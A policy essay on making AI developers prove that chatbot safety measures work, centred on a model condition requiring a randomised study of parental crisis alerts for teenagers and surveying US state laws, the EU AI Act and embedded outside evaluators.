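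In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend it. The officials refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage, and that the state can cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. This condition is stricter than a patient count, but the letter gives no figure for consistent safety. The board can only advise. The office that negotiated the deal also judges the results, which makes it harder for the office to admit the deal was a mistake.

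Utah also has a phased pilot that is closer to parental alerts. The Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat* describes a mental health app for young people that participating school districts are introducing. The app is meant to recognise when a human should step in.

### A model condition for a parental crisis alert

The following condition is for a large developer that wants to offer its full chatbot to teenagers. It assumes that a regulator has authority over the chatbot, and its figures are starting points rather than established standards. The "restricted version" has no memory of past conversations, does not role-play as a friend or partner, and limits use to one hour a day.

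1. Permission. For 12 months, the developer may offer the full version to 13- to 17-year-olds who have linked a parent or another trusted adult. Other teenagers get the restricted version. The regulator allows this because it expects the alerts to reduce the risk.
2. Study. Researchers chosen by the regulator enrol 1,200 teenagers from consenting families when the software detects a crisis. A random half trigger an alert immediately. For the rest, the developer holds the alert back for seven days. Everyone sees helpline details. A teenager who describes a plan and has the means to carry it out triggers an alert at once and doesn't enter the study.
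3. Outcome. The researchers count teenagers who got no help from another person within seven days. They must get an answer from at least 80% of each group.
4. Success and failure. The alerts pass if the 95% confidence interval shows a reduction above zero. They fail if they don't pass and the interval rules out a reduction of 10 percentage points. Anything else is unclear, and the researchers enrol another 1,200 teenagers within six months.
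5. Protocol. The researchers register it before the first family enrols and may change it only with the regulator's published agreement.
6. Data. The researchers have direct access to group assignments, alert times and model versions. The developer can't see outcomes by group while the study is running.
7. Detection. Every quarter, outside clinicians run 1,100 secret test conversations that should trigger an alert. At least 80% must do so within an hour.
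8. Milestones. The first family enrols before the launch. The study has 400 teenagers by month 3, 850 by month 6 and all 1,200 by month 8. The regulator has the result by month 10.
9. Publication. The researchers publish the full result by month 11, whatever it is. The developer may remove only personal data and details that would help people evade detection.
10. Model updates. Both groups get every update at the same time. Before the developer replaces the model or changes the detection software, it repeats the secret tests. If detection falls by more than 5 points, it fixes the problem before release. A change to the alert's wording or timing after the study requires a new study within nine months. No update extends a deadline.
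11. Deadline. If there is no valid result by month 12, the developer can't open new full-version accounts for teenagers. Three months later, all teenagers move to the restricted version.
12. Failure. If the alerts fail, all teenagers move to the restricted version within 30 days and stay there until another safety measure passes a study of the same size. Families may keep the alerts unless the study found that they caused harm, but the developer may no longer advertise them as protection.
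13. Deposit. The developer puts $36 million in escrow and loses $4 million for each month of delay. After three months, the regulator takes over the study and pays for it from the remaining $24 million.
14. Decision. A named official decides within 30 days of the result and publishes the reasons. An independent safety committee can stop the study at any time. The limits stay in force during an appeal unless a court orders otherwise.

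The study is larger than the earlier example of 350 in each group because it allows for missing answers and is designed for 90% power. If 480 teenagers in each group answer, and 40% of the comparison group get no help, the chances of each verdict are roughly as follows.

| True share who get no help with alerts | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no effect) | 2.5% | 9% | 88.5% |
| 35% | 36% | 28% | 36% |
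| 30% | 90% | 7% | 2.5% |

Doubling the study after an unclear result guarantees a verdict. With 960 answers in each group, the margin of error is less than 5 points, so a result that doesn't show an improvement will always rule out a 10-point one. Alerts that help modestly can fail this test, so a regulator that considers a 5-point improvement worthwhile should pay for a study about four times as large.

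If one in 1,000 enrolled teenagers has a detected crisis each month, the study needs about 150,000 consenting families. If 12% of those invited agree, as in the Reddit experiment, the developer has to invite about 1.25 million. A large developer could do this, but a small one would need to share a study with others.

Researchers also have to question the comparison group without revealing a crisis to parents who haven't received an alert. They could send the same short survey to many enrolled families, most of whose children are fine. On the eighth day, a counsellor should contact every teenager in the study who still has no help, so that the comparison group would go without an alert for only a week. The study can't measure whether alerts help in the most urgent cases, because withholding alerts in those cases would be hard to defend.

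### Ways to comply without producing an answer

The easiest way to evade a condition is to submit something other than the required result, so the condition should list what doesn't count, such as the number of alerts sent, parents' satisfaction and scores on the developer's own tests. Utah officials did this in a November 2026 draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and lists five things that don't qualify. Without such a definition, a doctor who clicked "approve" on 200 prescriptions at once could count as a reviewer.

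A developer could also cancel the alerts in month 9 and announce a different measure. Under the model condition, this would not extend the deadline, because the permission covers the chatbot rather than the alerts. Replacing the underlying model would not extend it either.

Losing participants is a less obvious way to avoid the condition. If 40% of families stop responding, the result counts as missing under the model condition, so the developer pays. But the developer doesn't contact the families itself, and it would be unfair to charge it for the researchers' poor work. An outside auditor should decide who was at fault before anyone draws on the deposit.

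The developer could improve its chances by treating the study families unusually well, for example by phoning parents after each alert. The protocol should require that study families get the same service as every other linked family. Families who consent are probably more attentive than average, so even an honest study may overstate how well the alerts work. Researchers can check for this by comparing how quickly parents inside and outside the study open alerts.

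Age classification is harder to police. If the developer's software starts to classify more 16-year-olds as adults, those teenagers get the full version with no alerts and disappear from the study. A sudden fall in the number of teenage accounts should trigger an audit, in which outsiders estimate how many users with adult accounts are under 18. The auditors will miss some, because many teenagers lie about their age and developers have little reason to catch them.

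Finally, the developer can sue. The maker of the German migraine app kept its listing for well over a year this way, and no regulator can write a condition that a judge can't suspend. Registering the protocol and publishing the result would at least give the court good evidence. The deposit can also keep shrinking during the case, unless the judge stops that too.

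## Who could set such conditions for AI developers

The model condition for parental alerts requires a regulator with the power to decide whether a developer may offer its chatbot to teenagers. Most places have no such regulator, so a company can release a general chatbot without permission. Insurers and health services can't set conditions by refusing to pay for the chatbot, because most people use it for free.

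Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that patients who want insurance to cover a treatment usually need a licensed provider and a product on the insurer's list. Insurers therefore help keep unapproved treatments out of ordinary medical care, even without an inspector present. A chatbot regulator would have to do this itself or get help from someone who controls something the developer wants.

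### Bodies with some power over developers

| Body | What it could demand | What it could threaten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A study of any product offered to teenagers | Fines or a ban | Courts may block the law |
| Regulator | Evidence for a safety claim | Fines or a binding order | It often acts only after something goes wrong |
| Government buyer | A study written into the contract | Not renewing | It reaches only what it buys |
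| Large corporate customer | A trial among its own customers | Switching supplier | It cares mostly about its own losses |
| Insurer | Evidence before it offers cover | Higher premiums or no cover | Developers may not need the cover |
| App store | Evidence before it lists an app for teenagers | Removing the app | People can use a browser instead |

Only a legislature can create the authority that the model condition needs. Its laws can also cover free products, which buyers can't influence. But US judges have blocked several state laws meant to protect children online, mostly on free-speech grounds, so a condition on chatbots for teenagers could be in court for years.

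Some regulators could ask for evidence under existing laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that advertise claims they can't support, and for health claims it expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". If a developer advertised that its alerts prevent suicide, the commission could ask for the study. The developer could avoid this by saying only that the alerts are "designed to support families". In September 2025 the commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children. With such an order, the commission can uncover only studies that already exist, including those a company has kept private.

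Among government buyers, school systems have the best chance of getting evidence about teenagers, but they need to secure access to the data before they sign a contract. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency did not provide complete data on time.

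Corporate customers often hold the outcome data that developers lack. A bank with an AI assistant in its app knows which account holders later lost money to fraud. If the developer let the bank control a scam filter, the bank could turn it on for a random half of its account holders and compare fraud losses between the two groups. No corporate customer has similar data about teenagers who use a chatbot at home.

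An insurer can make evidence a condition of cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer could offer to drop the exclusion for companies whose safety measures a study had found effective. The offer would mainly influence businesses that use AI, since the richest developers can pay many claims themselves.

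Apple and Google control which apps most phones can easily install, and they can act quickly. In November 2018, Apple removed the social network Tumblr from its store after child sexual abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. A month later, Tumblr announced a ban on all adult content. An app store could use the same power to ask an AI developer for a study, but Google also sells its own chatbot, Gemini, so it shouldn't judge whether a rival's study is good enough.

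### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the laws below requires a developer to study whether a safety measure reduces harm to people, though a few come close.

| Law or code | Status | Main requirements | Evidence that a measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Monitoring plans and incident reports | Data on performance and compliance |
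| EU AI Act, ban on AI-made sexual abuse images | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Adequate safeguards | Safeguards should "demonstrably" work |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Plans, incident reports and outside evaluations | Estimates of severe risks |
| California SB 53 | In force | Plans and incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Plans and incident reports | None |
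| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Plans, incident reports and yearly audits | None, since audits check compliance |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Standards for outside verifiers | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A voluntary verification pilot | Depends on the state's standards |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Outside assessments every six months | Checks that developers mitigate catastrophic risks |

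### State laws and the federal bill

The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophes. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hundred separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't meet that definition because they wouldn't be a single incident.

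The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and what measures they take against them. Developers don't have to estimate how much any measure achieves. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

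California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but many frameworks promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether they have done what they promised. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so some companies may do more in practice.

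The fines may even encourage vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will stop 99% of staged attacks, while another promises "appropriate" protection. If both filters stop 95%, only the developer that gave a number has clearly broken its promise. A legislature could fix this by requiring every framework to include a measurable target for each main safety measure.

New York's new oversight office can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could require developers to publish their evidence on whether their safety measures work without the state passing another law. A court might limit such a requirement to catastrophic risks, because those are the subject of the existing law. The state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

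Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

An auditor can confirm that a developer monitors for misuse, as its framework promises, without finding out whether the monitoring stops anyone. The audit would be more useful if the framework also promised a study of whether it does, with a deadline, because the auditor could then check whether the study had happened. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be financially independent of the developers, but each developer still hires its own auditor.

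California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot create a role for independent verification organisations but don't require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues explain that SB 813 lets qualified organisations earn a state designation. Connecticut will choose up to five organisations to check AI systems against the state's risk standards, and companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Connecticut could withhold this benefit, much as a payer can withhold money. It could grant the benefit for a year and renew it only if the company had completed a study.

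California's SB 243, a 2025 law covering companion chatbots, is probably the closest state law to parental alerts. From July 2027, it requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. As with OpenAI's count of hotline referrals, a higher number wouldn't show that users were safer. California would learn more by also asking what happened to a sample of those users.

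The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, which Congress hasn't passed, would require assessments by organisations licensed through the US Department of Commerce. These organisations would verify that very large developers are mitigating catastrophic risks, which is closer to checking whether a safety measure works than auditing paperwork is. Another federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override some state AI laws, which may include any conditions states set now.

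### European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. But a company could show that a person still reviews every rejected applicant without finding out whether the reviews prevent unfair rejections. A general chatbot usually doesn't count as high-risk, so the rule wouldn't normally cover its parental alerts.

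The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter on monitoring, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists monitoring as applying to some product-linked systems since August 2026. This probably makes little difference yet, because the requirements that providers would monitor against haven't taken effect.

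The same regulation replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by September 2, 2027. The European Commission could use the guidance to recommend measuring real outcomes with a comparison group, though companies wouldn't have to follow that recommendation.

The new ban on AI-made sexual abuse images comes closer to requiring proof. It covers sexual images of children and realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. A company breaks the law if its system can foreseeably produce such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's introduction, adequate safeguards "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing them. The introduction guides courts but isn't binding by itself, and it gives no numerical threshold or study design. Still, tests are better evidence here than for suicide prevention,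 because making the image is already much of the harm.

The Commission's AI Office could create something like a conditional approval. It supervises chatbots that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and if it investigates one, the company can offer commitments that the AI Office then makes binding. A developer with a weak image filter could commit to improving it and to an independent study with a deadline. If the developer missed the deadline, the AI Office could charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be about $8 million a day, while the model condition's deposit shrinks by $4 million a month. But the commitments have to ensure compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office couldn't demand a study of parental alerts unless the alerts were relevant to one of the Act's rules.

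For the models themselves, developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

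Companies that sign the code agree to monitor their models after release and estimate the likelihood and severity of each severe risk. They also agree to use independent evaluators, but the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to how safety measures perform in use.

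### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also voluntarily given some outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

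The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

A developer's power to redact can limit what the public learns from an outside assessment. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main estimate and said that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration, but readers couldn't check much of the evidence behind this criticism.

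Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and there are far more of them. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed over 60,000 of them in 2022. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation still relies on developers' goodwill, and that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI with the people they assess.

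Assessors with this much access could solve one of the hardest problems in a study of parental alerts by checking which users were in each group, when alerts went out and whether the developer had excluded anyone. But they can't order the developer to run the study or limit its product if the result is bad. A legislature could make them more useful by requiring developers to grant access for approved studies, and by letting an independent official, rather than the developer, decide what to redact.

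### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse helps the regulator insist on good tests. It also gives companies a reason to behave well after approval, because they will need the regulator's permission for their next product. This pressure could be stronger on AI developers than on drug companies, because they release new products much more often. For example, a regulator might refuse to consider a new feature for teenagers until the developer had finished its overdue study of the last one.

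Even so, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this approach fits the most advanced AI. One reason is that developers and their customers keep changing AI systems, so it's unclear when a system becomes a new product that needs another approval.

This is less of a problem for a scheme limited to named safety measures. A regulator can define a parental alert by what should trigger it, who receives it and how quickly, and that definition can still apply after the model changes. The alert may work less well after the change, so the model condition requires new tests. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model decides whether the app sends alerts, so the condition should apply to that company. No condition on a company can stop someone who downloads a model's weights from removing its filters.

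Carpenter and Ezell are also concerned about deep uncertainty. Drug regulators have measured liver damage for decades and know how to look for it, but AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined. US stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI, and note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems.

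The uncertainty is manageable for parental alerts, because researchers know which harm they want to prevent and can count how many teenagers get help. A regulator could require a filter against biological weapons to block a minimum share of staged attacks, but couldn't use that share to work out how likely a catastrophe was. A scheme for named measures would also miss harms that nobody had anticipated. State laws that require incident reports would still be useful, because the reports can reveal some of those harms.

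AI risks can also cross borders. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves could copy an unreleased AI model and use it anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicine. It matters little for parental alerts, since an alert that fails in Texas doesn't endanger a teenager in France. It matters more for scam filters, because fraudsters can switch to a foreign product. A national condition can offer only limited protection against biological weapons, because one poorly protected model anywhere could be enough for an attacker.

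Narrowing the scheme helps less with enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even drug companies leave many required studies unfinished. A regulator can easily see that a chatbot is available to teenagers, but it needs the developer's records to study the alerts, and it must be willing to act if the study is late.

Carpenter and Ezell don't consider these obstacles permanent. The US government gained the power to remove dangerous drugs from sale in 1906, but drug companies didn't have to prove their products were effective until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules before building a full approval system. A trial scheme for one or two safety measures would fit that advice. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

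### Delays to useful products

Unlike drugs, most AI products don't have to wait for approval, so a new condition would add work and might delay them. Supporters of conditions for AI therefore can't use the usual defence of accelerated approval, that it gets products to people sooner. They have to show that the evidence is worth the extra work and any delay.

A regulator that wants a study should publish an acceptable design before the condition starts, so that companies don't have to guess. Europe's AI Act shows the risk of late guidance. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly bought time. The European Union acknowledges that the burden was "heavier than expected", and blames delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*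 (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

Small companies would have the most trouble meeting such a condition. Suppose a companion app has 20,000 teenage users and 12% of their families agree to join a study. If one in 1,000 of those teenagers has a detected crisis each month, the app would need about 42 years to enrol the 1,200 that the model condition requires. A regulator could let such companies join a shared study instead of exempting them, or let them offer teenagers a restricted version until a similar alert had passed elsewhere.

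A condition can also discourage safety measures. If only developers that offer alerts have to study them, a developer can avoid the study by not offering alerts. The requirement should therefore apply to every product with a similar risk. The rules need to let developers fix a dangerous fault immediately, even if this makes the study harder to interpret.

Delaying a product can hurt people too. A teenager who can't afford a tutor may learn a lot from a chatbot, and someone who is afraid to talk to a doctor may ask it about a symptom first. These benefits are a good reason not to demand proof before every release, but a much weaker reason not to study alerts on a chatbot that is already available, because most teenagers could keep using it during the study. For a large developer, the study would mainly require a few million dollars, some staff time and a one-week delay in alerts for about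 600 teenagers. That delay is serious, and it is justified only if someone has the authority to act on the findings.
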